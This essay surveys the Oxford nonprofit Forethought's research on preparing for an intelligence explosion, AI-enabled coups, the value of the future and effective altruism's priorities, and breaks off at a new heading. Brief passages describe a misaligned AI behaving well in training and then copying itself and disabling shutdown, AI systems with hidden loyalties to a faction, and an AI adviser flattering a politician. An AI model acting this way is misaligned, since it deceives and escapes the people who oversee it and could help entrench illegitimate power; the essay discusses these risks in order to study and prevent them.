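# Forethought's strategy: preparing for advanced AI beyond technical alignment

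## The founding argument: why alignment would not be enough (2024 to March 2025)

Forethought is a small research nonprofit in Oxford that studies how the world might get through a fast transition to very advanced AI. Max Dalton, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started it in mid-2024. MacAskill, the best known of the four, is a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Forethought calls its subject macrostrategy, meaning research on which large-scale problems matter most for the long-term future and in what order to tackle them.

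Forethought took its name from the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, an older organisation in which MacAskill was also involved. The founders built the new group out of the old one because that gave them working operations from the start, but the team and the project were new. On its *Donate* page, Forethought says it hopes to continue the work of three bodies that no longer exist: the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, both at Oxford University, and the Worldview Investigations team at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Forethought has stayed small, with thirteen people shown on its *About us* page, and private individuals fund its work.

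Forethought's theory of change, its account of how its activities lead to the results it wants, is to research neglected topics in AI strategy, share the findings, and find particular people to carry out the useful ideas. One staff member, Stefan Torges, is responsible for finding those people. The reasons to expect this to work are mostly historical. Early writing on AI risk by Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and a few others helped to create much of today's work on reducing that risk, and Forethought thinks the path from research to action is shorter now because people in governments and AI companies are already interested. The precedent is real, but it was selected because it succeeded, and nobody keeps a list of the neglected ideas from the same years that went nowhere.

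Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any cognitive task about as well as a human expert. Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than any human at almost all such tasks. Technical alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. The most serious risk it addresses is AI takeover, in which misaligned systems seize control from humans. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research.

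Forethought introduced itself to the public on 11 March 2025, and its main argument came out the same day in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against the view, which they find common among people who expect superintelligence, that a good outcome depends only on alignment. They want people to start work now on the whole range of problems that a fast transition would bring, and they call this work AGI preparedness. Forethought's LessWrong announcement described the paper as the high-level agenda for its future work.

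### From research effort to a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse start by comparing how fast human and AI research effort grow. The world's human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers needed to make the same contribution, and they estimate its growth by multiplying two trends. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the number of AI workers of a given ability can grow 25-fold a year. That figure excludes gains from making the systems more intelligent and from improvements developers make after a model's initial training. Including the post-training improvements would raise it to 75-fold.

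They describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human research effort, which is the ratio of 2,400% to 4% a year. Doubling times are a better comparison for quantities that compound. At these rates AI effort doubles every eleven weeks and human effort every eighteen years, a ratio of about 80. The argument still holds with the smaller ratio, because total research effort grows at roughly the AI rate once AI's contribution matches the human one. Before then, growth in AI effort has little effect on the total. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse thought that parity was likely within two decades and possible within a few years.

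More researchers do not bring proportionally more progress, though. People working at the same time duplicate one another, and the easy ideas go first. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a standard growth equation:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $S$ is research effort, $\lambda$ captures the duplication, $\beta$ captures the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and $\alpha$ is a constant. With values from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues ($\lambda = 0.75$, $\beta = 2.4$), 4% annual growth in effort sustains 1.25% annual growth in technology. To fit a century of progress into a decade, technology must advance ten times faster. Effort must first jump by a factor of $10^{1/0.75}$, about 21.5, and then grow by 40% a year to keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find. After ten years, effort would be $21.5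 \times 1.4^{10}$, or roughly 620, times its original level.

In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI reaches parity, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the following decade, which the equation turns into more than three hundred years of progress at the old rate. (Later on they give ten-billion-fold as the low end, which does not match their own scenario. The conclusion survives on the smaller figure.)

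One obvious objection is that thinking is only part of research, and more of it would not shorten drug trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could keep average progress high while slower fields lag, and that laboratories with so much more thinking available would plan each experiment far better. Even if offsetting the remaining delays took another tenfold increase in research effort, they expect the growth in effort to be more than enough.

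In one footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a more pessimistic scenario in which extra researchers soon have nothing useful to do except wait for experiments that must happen one after another, so the growth rate of technology rises only with the logarithm of effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort would then raise that rate from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, still above the 15% needed for a tenfold speed-up. But the calculation ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede that once this is included, the case "no longer seems clear". A century of progress in a decade is therefore less certain than the huge multiples suggest, and depends heavily on how far research can get without waiting for physical processes.

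### The grand challenges

Faster technological change would be a problem because people and institutions would not speed up by the same factor. If they did, history would run faster but end up in the same place. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten, so that the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. For people living at normal speed, this would be like a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

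Forethought uses the term "grand challenges" for developments that force important, hard-to-reverse decisions during such a period. MacAskill and Moorhouse count a development as a grand challenge if decisions about it shift the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the difference in value between two outcomes: immediate, painless human extinction, and a civilisation whose members all work together, from perfect moral motives, for the best outcome. They set this threshold low on purpose. A technology that let a totalitarian regime hold 1% of all resources for ever would meet it, although humanity would survive and mostly prosper.

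| Grand challenge | What it could look like |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | A misaligned system behaves well in training, then copies itself and disables the means of shutting it down. |
| Highly destructive technologies | Someone builds a lethal insect-sized drone for every person alive; the whole stock fits in one large aircraft hangar. |
| Concentration of power | A dictator with robot soldiers and police no longer needs human supporters who might desert him. |
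| Value lock-in | A regime saves a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and staffs its bureaucracy from that copy indefinitely. |
| AI agents and digital minds | Under a rule of one vote per AI, the systems that copy themselves fastest win the elections. |
| Space governance | The first country to industrialise space outgrows all the others without firing a shot. |
| New competitive pressures | Countries that cut corners on safety grow faster, and careful ones lower their standards to keep up. |
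| Epistemic disruption | AI argues so well for falsehoods that people stop listening to its sound arguments too. |
| Abundance | Everyone could afford thousands of AI and robot assistants, or a few owners could keep the gains. |
| Unknown unknowns | A conceptual discovery overturns the plans people made for everything else. |

Lock-in means that institutions or values become very hard to change for a very long time. Digital minds are AI systems that may have experiences or interests that matter morally.

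The challenges are varied, and few of them concern the design of AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse draw a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, when most of the problems had nothing to do with steam engines themselves. Addressing one challenge can also make another worse. Merging all AGI development into one project might reduce the competitive pressure to cut corners, but it would give enormous power to whoever ran the project.

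### Why not leave the rest to aligned AI?

Someone can accept all of this and still argue that alignment is the only thing worth working on now, because most of these problems will arrive with superintelligence or after it. If the superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over, and preparations such as a treaty on asteroid mining won't matter. If it is aligned, it will draft a better treaty than any human could, and handle the other problems better too.

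MacAskill and Moorhouse accept much of this. They agree, for example, that spending money today to search for new drugs by hand achieves little if AI will soon search far faster. But they dispute the assumption that aligned superintelligence will arrive while the useful options are still open, and that the people who have access to it will be able and willing to use it well.

Timing fails most plainly in the case of a human power grab. A group inside a government or an AI company could take control with AI of intermediate ability, well short of superintelligence. When superintelligence does arrive, it will answer to them, and nobody else will be in a position to ask it to restore the balance. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before AI takeover, because a takeover is surely easier for AI systems that have willing humans, with power of their own, on their side. (An AI-enabled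 coup, as Forethought came to call it, is a seizure of power by one person or a small group using advanced AI in place of human supporters.)

The chance to solve some other problems passes before the problems arise. At present neither the United States nor China can be sure of winning the race to superintelligence, so both have reason to prefer an agreement that guarantees them 20% of what follows to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it has nothing to gain by signing. Opportunities can also pass because institutions are slow to change. The last major space treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, so the new agreements that MacAskill and Moorhouse expected by about 2027 might still bind when the race for off-world resources begins. The bargain between the superpowers is the more striking example, but I think it is the weaker one on MacAskill and Moorhouse's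 own evidence.

It needs a promise that will bind a future winner. MacAskill and Moorhouse say little about how to make such a promise credible, beyond hoping that AI could help, which would leave part of the problem to the systems they argued against waiting for.

Good advice also has to reach decision-makers, and they have to take it. In early 2025, American and British civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best publicly available models. Procurement and data rules change slowly, so a government could go through the fastest part of the transition without the tools that would help it most. Early choices also shape the advice itself. An AI adviser might flatter a politician and help him entrench himself, or it might refuse and push him to reconsider. Which it does depends on its AI character, meaning stable dispositions such as when it refuses, how honest it is and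 whose interests it weighs. Companies are already writing specifications for AI character, and the norms they set could carry over to superintelligent advisers. This is the most robust part of the reply, because even if aligned superintelligence could solve every remaining problem, somebody would still have to ask it and act on the answer.

Nanotechnology and technology for reshaping human preferences fail the test because they would probably come late in the explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore see limited value in preparing for them now, beyond having a few people who understand them. Part of space governance can also wait, if countries agree early not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System until better advisers exist.

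MacAskill and Moorhouse call for more work both on alignment and on preparing for digital minds and space settlement, but they do not say how to divide people or money between them. Most of the gains from that preparation depend on first avoiding AI takeover, so it is worth less if alignment is less likely to succeed.

### How fast could it go?

A century of technological progress in a decade does not require AI to speed up its own improvement, but MacAskill and Moorhouse give that possibility roughly even odds, and it would make the transition far more abrupt. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), another Forethought paper from March 2025, sets out the condition for such self-acceleration.

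If AI can do all the work of AI research on a fixed stock of chips, better software means more or better artificial researchers on the same chips, and they improve the software further. But each improvement is harder to find than the last. Whether progress speeds up depends on the returns to research, $r$, which is the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. At $r = 1$, progress stays exponential. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. For example, if $r$ is 1.2 and the first doubling of cumulative effort takes a year, the next takes about ten and a half months and the one after that nine. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. At $r = 0.8$, each doubling takes longer than the last.

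Eth and Davidson estimated $r$ by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Software has probably improved faster, so $r$ is probably above 1. They also examined two constraints on progress, the limited computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new system, and concluded that efficiency gains might ease both. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guessed that such an explosion has about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten years of progress in that time.

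These estimates rest on thin data. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years as the research workforce, so some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to the added computing power, which would not keep growing in an explosion on fixed hardware. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the EA Forum, argues more broadly that the data are weak and the models misspecified. It describes the evidence for increasing returns as suggestive but highly uncertain, and calls targeted experiments the best way forward.

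Models of this kind usually make the rate of improvement proportional to some power of current capability, $\dot{A} = kA^{p}$. Whenever $p$ exceeds 1, the curve has a vertical asymptote, meaning that capability becomes infinite at a finite date. Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally, but the curve might fit for a while. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that the equation lets every gain feed back instantly. In reality, it takes time for one system to help build the next. Ord calls this the generation time. If it has a fixed minimum, only finitely many generations fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so there is no asymptote however large the gains become.

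Ord proves that an asymptote requires generation times to shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and gains to add up without limit. If the $n$th generation takes $1/n$ years, the sum is infinite, and there is no asymptote however fast capability grows. If it takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years, gains that dwindle as $1/n$ are enough. Actual loops take seconds for rewriting the software around a model, months for a better training run, and decades for a new way of making chips. Ord thinks it very unlikely that they can all shrink towards zero. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate, settle into a very fast exponential, and later level off.

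This weakens the most extreme scenarios but leaves Forethought's premise mostly intact. As Ord notes, AI that merely made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, would deliver a decade of AI progress every year. His doubts about whether an explosion will happen and when AGI will arrive are more awkward for Forethought. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he thought self-improvement probably would not cause an explosion, though he found one credible. He also thought AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

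*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research group GovAI, collects the main early figures on automation. At Anthropic, AI systems were completing 26% of internal AI R&D with only high-level supervision by August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. At OpenAI, systems routinely finished research tasks that would take staff days. GovAI adds that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and that copies of a capable system could add the equivalent of millions more.

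Even if the 26% of the work done by AI took no time and the rest went on as before, research would move only about 1.35 times as fast, which is not an explosion. The rate of change is more informative. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse proposed agreeing in advance on a trigger point to mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the labour of machine learning researchers. Seventeen months later, on a roughly comparable measure, Anthropic had reached just over half that level.

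## Power concentration and the quality of the future (April to August 2025)

Forethought's first detailed work on the dangers that could arrive before aligned superintelligence was about human power grabs. In April 2025 it published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. In August MacAskill published *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how good the future would be if humanity avoided both extinction and AI takeover. The report is the better test of Forethought's theory of change because it makes specific recommendations to companies and governments. The essays give a more general reason to care about problems that humanity would survive.

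### How AI could make coups easier

A few people can start a coup, but they need many others to go along with it. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough because they persuaded the rest of the armed forces not to intervene. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, partly because soldiers and officials can refuse an unlawful order or carry it out so slowly that it fails. Several commanders refused orders during South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024. In Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, Stefan Torges writes that this probably prevented something worse.

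The report's summary in Forethought's *Our research* describes three ways AI could remove this check. A political or military leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. The leaders of an AI project could give their systems hidden loyalties, so that the systems seem to do their official jobs while serving someone else. A few senior people in a company or government could get exclusive access to superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, weapons development and hacking, and build up power until they could stage a coup.

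A law could forbid open loyalties. Hidden loyalties are harder to deal with because inspectors may miss them, especially if one company's systems are far ahead of any the inspectors can use.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for hidden loyalties, and share their most capable models with several outside parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading AI projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

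Some of these measures could work against each other. 80,000 Hours notes that closer government oversight might stop a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. Sharing capable models spreads power but can also spread dangerous abilities. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing them widely when that is safe, and otherwise only with several trusted bodies such as Congress and auditors.

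Alignment does not solve the problem, because a perfectly aligned system would help stage a coup if whoever it served wanted one. Alignment may even remove a deterrent, since someone who doubts that an AI is aligned has good reason not to hand it an army it might keep. If the plotter goes ahead anyway, misaligned systems get an unusually good chance to seize power themselves, because no human soldiers are left to restrain them.

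Some concentration of power might also reduce other risks. A single AI developer would have no competitors pushing it to skimp on safety, and fewer people could get the means to make a biological weapon. 80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international agreements and technical work could reduce the same risks, and that the struggle to become the single winner could make everyone more reckless. It leaves open whether the net effect on other AI risks would be good or bad.

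The experts 80,000 Hours spoke to also disagree about whether deliberate seizures of power are the main danger. If AI companies came to provide most of a government's revenue, the government would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy and productive. It might gradually come to serve those companies while elections went on as usual. Audits for hidden loyalties would not prevent this, because it could happen without anyone breaking a rule.

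### Attention, advice and practice

The coups report got attention quickly. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that the organisation added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its ranking in June 2025. It was unsure how likely or severe they were. It thought the problem might deserve new people even more than AI takeover does, or might prove less pressing once others had looked into it. The profile it wrote for the change, *AI-enabled power grabs*, listed the coups report first in its reading list.

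A fuller profile titled "Extreme power concentration" later replaced it. By January 2026 the problem ranked second, behind power-seeking AI and ahead of engineered pandemics, according to the copy of the ranking in Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026).

According to Forethought, 80,000 Hours said that Forethought's research was one of the main influences on the new ranking. The research therefore influenced an organisation that guides people's careers, but the ranking is weak evidence that outsiders checked the argument and agreed. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the fuller profile, is a Forethought researcher, as 80,000 Hours said when it interviewed her, and she co-wrote the coups report with two others.

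Although 80,000 Hours ranks the risk highly, it knew of only a few dozen people working on it, and in September 2025 it knew of one public grant programme, worth $4 million. It advises most people to bear the problem in mind rather than work on it directly, because there are few jobs and clumsy work could give ambitious people ideas about seizing power or set off a scramble for it. It also recommends less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs".

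The evidence on Forethought's advice to AI companies comes from Forethought itself, which says that its research has fed into their plans and that it advises staff at leading companies. It names no company that has adopted a safeguard as a result. Confidentiality might explain this, but outsiders can't tell whether the advice has changed any company's rules. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) still listed getting companies to put safeguards in place as a plan for 2026, along with supporting research on detecting hidden loyalties and handing military policy work to better-placed organisations. The handover makes sense for such a small group, which had a baseline budget of $4.1 million for 2026.

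In his 2026 proposals, Torges describes democratic oversight of AI in surveillance and the use of force as "currently not in place and not on track to happen". He cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude was used in the American raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and for targeting in the conflict with Iran. AI companies cannot easily police such uses, partly because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

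Torges's proposals are more specific than the 2025 principles. For the armed forces, he suggests limits on how much autonomous force one person can command, a requirement that several people authorise its use, and restrictions on where weapons will operate. He wants logs of government AI use to count as federal records, and he wants national security whistleblowers to be able to talk to Congress. He also suggests testing model specifications, which set out how an AI system should behave, against hard cases in government work.

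He sees an opportunity in the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass, and in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which drew lawmakers' attention to autonomous weapons and surveillance. He accepts that some of his proposed rules could slow the government's adoption of AI. That matters if a democracy has foreign rivals, so he prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly.

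Some of the same ideas have reached Congress. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June 2026, would require a very senior defence official to give written approval for high-consequence uses of AI, after testing, legal review and arrangements for keeping logs. The Pentagon would normally have to notify two congressional committees fifteen days before it first deployed a new category of such systems. The bill's published text does not credit Forethought, and the bill has no legal effect unless it passes. The notice to Congress matters more for preventing coups than the internal approval does, because coup plotters at the top could choose or pressure the official who signs.

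### Survival times flourishing

The *Better Futures* essays argue that a future could be rich and peaceful and still lose most of the value it could have had. This is a general answer to the objection that life might be comfortable even if power became extremely concentrated. On that view, AI could make ordinary people richer than today's billionaires, and rulers with nothing to fear would have less reason to be cruel. 80,000 Hours also mentions the objection and does not find it compelling.

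MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, writes the expected value of the future as a product:

$$V = S \times F$$

Here $S$ is the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, for example from extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI. $F$, which he calls flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. Technical alignment mostly raises $S$, while preventing a human dictatorship mostly raises $F$.

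MacAskill's estimates are close to 80% for survival and 10% for flourishing, which gives an expected value of 8% of the best feasible future. Making survival certain without changing flourishing would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. If survival stayed at 80% but every surviving future were as good as possible, the expected value would be 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

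The ratio of the two gains is $\frac{S}{1-S} \times \frac{1-F}{F}$, and it changes quickly with the inputs. The first three rows of this table use MacAskill's examples, and the last two apply the same formula to more optimistic views of flourishing.

| Survival | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
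| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |
| 80% | 50% | 10 points | 40 points | 4 |
| 80% | 80% | 16 points | 16 points | 1 |

These ratios compare complete solutions, which nobody can achieve for either problem. With the 80% and 10% figures, raising flourishing by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising survival by one point. Neither comparison accounts for how hard the gains are to achieve. A programme that removed 36% of the risk to survival would do as much good as one that closed 1% of the gap in flourishing, so the first would be the better use of money if it cost less. People know some ways to reduce particular catastrophic risks, but much less about how to improve a whole civilisation's distant future.

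MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view, so he claims only that work on flourishing is in the same range of priority as work on survival. He thinks neglect is a reason to work on flourishing, because most people already want to avoid catastrophe for selfish reasons, while few notice that a wonderful future could still fall far short of what is possible.

Multiplying survival by flourishing is valid because $F$ is defined as the value of the future given survival, and the other futures count as roughly zero. But an action that changes one factor can also change the other. For example, an audit that finds tampering with an AI system's goals could prevent both a takeover by AI and a coup by people. MacAskill describes another connection, which he credits to Philip Trammell. A world that only just avoids catastrophe is probably badly coordinated, so its future is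 likely to be worse than average, and saving it is less valuable than the simple model suggests.

### Why the target might be narrow

The 36-to-1 ratio depends on the low figure for flourishing, 10%. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by comparing gambles. Extinction counts as 0, and a best feasible future, one so good that there is only a 1-in-10,000 chance of matching or beating it, counts as 1. A future is worth 10% if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. The 10% figure is a stronger claim than it looks, because anyone who accepts it must think that surviving is, on average, no better than that gamble.

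Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view is not intuitively obvious. They add that a gamble with the better expected outcome can still be wrong to take, for instance because it imposes a huge risk on other people.

They ask the reader to imagine a hundred billion people, all free and very happy, with no war and an unspoilt Earth. Such a world could still be making an enormous moral mistake without noticing, as most past societies did. It might treat vast numbers of digital minds as property. Or it might let them outvote humans, which on some moral views would lose nearly everything worth having.

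A society might also fill itself with beings in constant bliss who have no friendships, knowledge or projects. That could be close to ideal if conscious experience is all that matters, but would lose most of the possible value if other things matter too. Similarly, leaving other star systems untouched would be best on some environmentalist views but a huge waste on views that value more flourishing lives. For many of these choices, no option is safe on every reasonable moral view.

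Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as a product of several factors, to show how one mistake could spoil an otherwise excellent future. Their toy version has five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages about 0.03. The average future is therefore worth about 6.5% as much as one at the 99.9th percentile, which scores 0.48.

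The result is sensitive to assumptions about the factors. If they all rose and fell together, because a society wise about one thing tends to be wise about the rest, the average future would be worth about 17% of the best. If they were independent but each fell between 0.8 and 1, it would be worth around 60%. So the low figure depends mainly on the assumption that a rich and free society could do almost arbitrarily badly on each factor. The examples of hidden moral mistakes have to justify that assumption. They show that such failures are possible, but it is much harder to judge how likely they are.

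One reader on the EA Forum argued that if the model had hundreds of factors, the average future would have almost none of the value of the best one, and work on flourishing would probably take priority however intractable it was. The result depends on the number of independent factors, which nobody knows, and this is a reason not to put much weight on the exact ratios.

The same reader objected that multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 can never represent a future worse than extinction, although a civilisation that spread suffering across the galaxy might be worse. MacAskill accepts that futures of extreme suffering matter and counts them under flourishing. He expects them to be rarer than missed opportunities for good, and tentatively gives suffering about four to ten times as much weight as happiness. If such futures are common, improving the future becomes even more important, but preventing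 the worst outcomes takes priority over reaching the best ones.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that most plausible moral theories are hard to satisfy. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, a future achieves even half of the possible value only if nearly all available resources are used in a very specific way. Their analysis covers only theories that can rank every pair of possible futures, including uncertain ones. They call this a very substantive assumption. Someone who thinks many good futures are incomparable could reject the scale used for the 10% figure.

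### Aiming, trading and locking in

*Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) warns against concluding that a near-best future is hopelessly unlikely because it is a narrow target, since people can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers designed them to fly. The chance of a near-best future therefore depends on whether anyone with enough power will be trying to reach one.

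Widespread agreement would help, provided that people converged on an accurate moral view and were motivated to act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this will happen. Objective moral truths, if they exist, might be too alien for people to care about. If there are none, people who start with different values may still disagree widely after careful reflection.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more plausible that a minority who want the best outcome could bargain for much of it. For example, they might give up influence on Earth in return for distant resources that other people hardly want. But once others know what the minority values, they can threaten to destroy those things or create their opposites. Successful extortion could cancel the gains from trade or leave the world worse off than if nobody had traded.

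Concentrated power would close off most of this route, since trade needs several parties who each control something. It would also leave moral reflection to a few people, who might never question their own views. 80,000 Hours allows that a ruler who cared about finding out what is right might instead encourage more reflection than would otherwise happen, although it would draw on a narrower range of experience.

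All this would matter less if later generations could correct early mistakes. In the past they often could, because dictators died, workers went on strike and foreign powers intervened. AI could weaken each of these forces. A government run by AI could preserve a dead ruler's values, and people would have no labour to withhold from an automated economy. If one state controlled the whole world, no foreign power would be left to intervene. Space settlement could also make early mistakes harder to correct. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that whoever reaches other star systems first might be able to defend them permanently, so the first wave of settlement could divide up almost everything humanity will ever be able to reach.

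The essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* uses such arguments to claim that people this century will be able to predictably influence the value of the far future. Predictability is the hardest part of this claim to establish, because an early decision could last for a million years without anyone now knowing whether its effects would be good or bad. The case is strongest for decisions that keep options open, such as preventing a dictatorship or making early agreements explicitly temporary, both of which MacAskill recommends. It is weaker for attempts to steer towards particular values, because those require a better idea of what the best futures contain.

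MacAskill doubts that anyone has such an idea, and thinks that committing to one vision of utopia now would be a great mistake. He proposes aiming instead for viatopia, a state of society that is not itself ideal but is very likely to lead to a very good future. He expects such a society to have very little existential risk, accommodate many moral views, keep many possible futures open, and make major decisions carefully and reflectively. In one version, society spends a long period reflecting collectively before making any irreversible choices.

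This definition describes viatopia by where it leads, so it does not specify which real institutions would qualify. Forethought's plans for 2026 still included the research question of whether liberal democracy is enough to reach a near-best future.

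## MacAskill's appeal to effective altruism, and the replies (from October 2025)

Forethought is small, and its research matters only if others act on it. In October 2025 its best-known member, MacAskill, asked effective altruists to make a good transition to a post-AGI society one of their main missions. His essay, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025), began as a memo for a meeting of people who run EA organisations. He then posted it on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where it started a long argument.

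EA had been through a bad few years. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's most prominent donors, turned out to have committed massive fraud. Meanwhile AI safety had become a separate field with its own institutions, and its groups were often displacing EA groups on university campuses.

### A third way

MacAskill had encountered two reactions to this. Some people, many of them heavily involved in AI safety, thought EA had done its job by noticing AI about ten years early and could now fade away. Others wanted EA to return to its original concerns, such as global health, animal welfare and effective giving. He rejects both and proposes a third way, in which EA keeps its older causes and adds the problems Forethought had been writing about.

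In effective altruism, a cause area is a broad problem to which the movement directs money and careers. MacAskill counts five current ones: global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biological risks, and "meta" work on the movement itself. His illustrative new list has sixteen. The additions include AI character, digital minds, the economic and political rights of AIs, AI-driven persuasion, AI tools for better reasoning and coordination, AI-enabled coups, the preservation of democracy, and space governance. He also adds macrostrategy, s-risks (futures containing vast amounts of suffering), and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence to AI-run institutions without anyone seizing power.

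He attached rough numbers to the proposal:

| Part of the movement | Target |
|---|---|
| Teaching material | 30% or more on areas outside the classic causes |
| Public debate online | About 50% on the transition to a post-AGI society |
| People's main work | About 15% outside the classic causes, rising to 30% or more |
| People considering a later move into these areas | 50% or more |

MacAskill gives no starting figures, so readers can't tell how large a change this would be. He also sets no target for money, although he thinks EA would do more good if it spread both people and money more widely across the list.

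Even the 15% target would greatly enlarge these fields. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs EA's main conferences and supports its local groups. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 2,700 people who had recently used CEA's programmes held high-impact jobs in 2025. Fifteen per cent of them would be about 400 people, roughly thirty times Forethought's staff.

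### Why effective altruists?

MacAskill thinks the AI-related problems other than alignment and biological risk are together at least as important as those two. They are also far more neglected. Fellowships train a steady stream of alignment researchers, and some employers offer new researchers about $1 million a year, including shares. Most of the other areas have almost no equivalent route for newcomers. He concludes that one more person going into these areas is generally worth more than one more in technical safety or safety-related governance.

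MacAskill also thinks the work suits people with EA habits of mind, who try to follow arguments wherever they lead, care about the scale of a problem, and change course quickly when the evidence changes. Some alignment researchers told him that such people are unusually valuable in their field too. Many of his examples are confidential. The named ones show that people connected with EA have done influential AI safety work, but not how well people from other backgrounds would have done with the same opportunities.

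MacAskill's other main reason is that EA has become "intellectually adrift". He thinks the Forum is dull and that much of the best thinking happens in private documents. Nick Laing, a Forum commenter, replied that a movement can do a lot of good without new ideas, and pointed out that the charity evaluator GiveWell had raised $310 million in a year from sources other than its largest funder. MacAskill answered that movements lose much of their potential impact when their priorities become fixed, as when environmentalists oppose nuclear power.

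A commenter, cb, argued more sharply that EA's troubles are a reason to look for something that would help EA, which is different from asking what would help the world. MacAskill calls the intellectual richness of the new areas a fortunate bonus, and his case is stronger if it doesn't depend on that richness.

The appeal also concerned how EA would use a coming flood of money. MacAskill expected people whose wealth came from AI to give away billions of dollars. In a footnote he sketches the movement as a production function:

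$$V = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $V$ is the good the movement does, $K$ is its money, $L$ is its labour, and $A$ covers its culture, institutions and knowledge. A 10% improvement in $A$ raises $V$ by 10%, which is a bigger gain when $K$ and $L$ are larger. MacAskill added that returns to money and labour diminish as a movement uses up its best opportunities. He therefore wanted leaders to put more effort into EA's culture, which he thought they were neglecting. He welcomed their work on growth but thought they worried too much about protecting the brand.

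His argument about students is weaker. If a typical member of a university group is 20 and needs three years to become useful in AI safety, recruits from 2025 start contributing in 2028 at the earliest. That may be too late for alignment if AGI comes soon, whereas many of the other areas stay relevant after alignment has succeeded or failed. But Forethought's case for acting early was that some of these opportunities close before superintelligence arrives, so a student who is too late to work on alignment may also be too late to help prevent a coup. His argument works better for digital minds or space governance.

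MacAskill did not want everyone to switch. He saw a reasonable chance that better-than-human AI would not arrive within ten years, and he planned to keep his own focus for the next five years and then reassess. He also warned that the new areas had few organisations or fellowships to join, much like work on AI takeover around 2014. He expected that for a while a few people would do the groundwork while most built careers elsewhere and looked for a chance to move in.

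### If AI takeover is very likely

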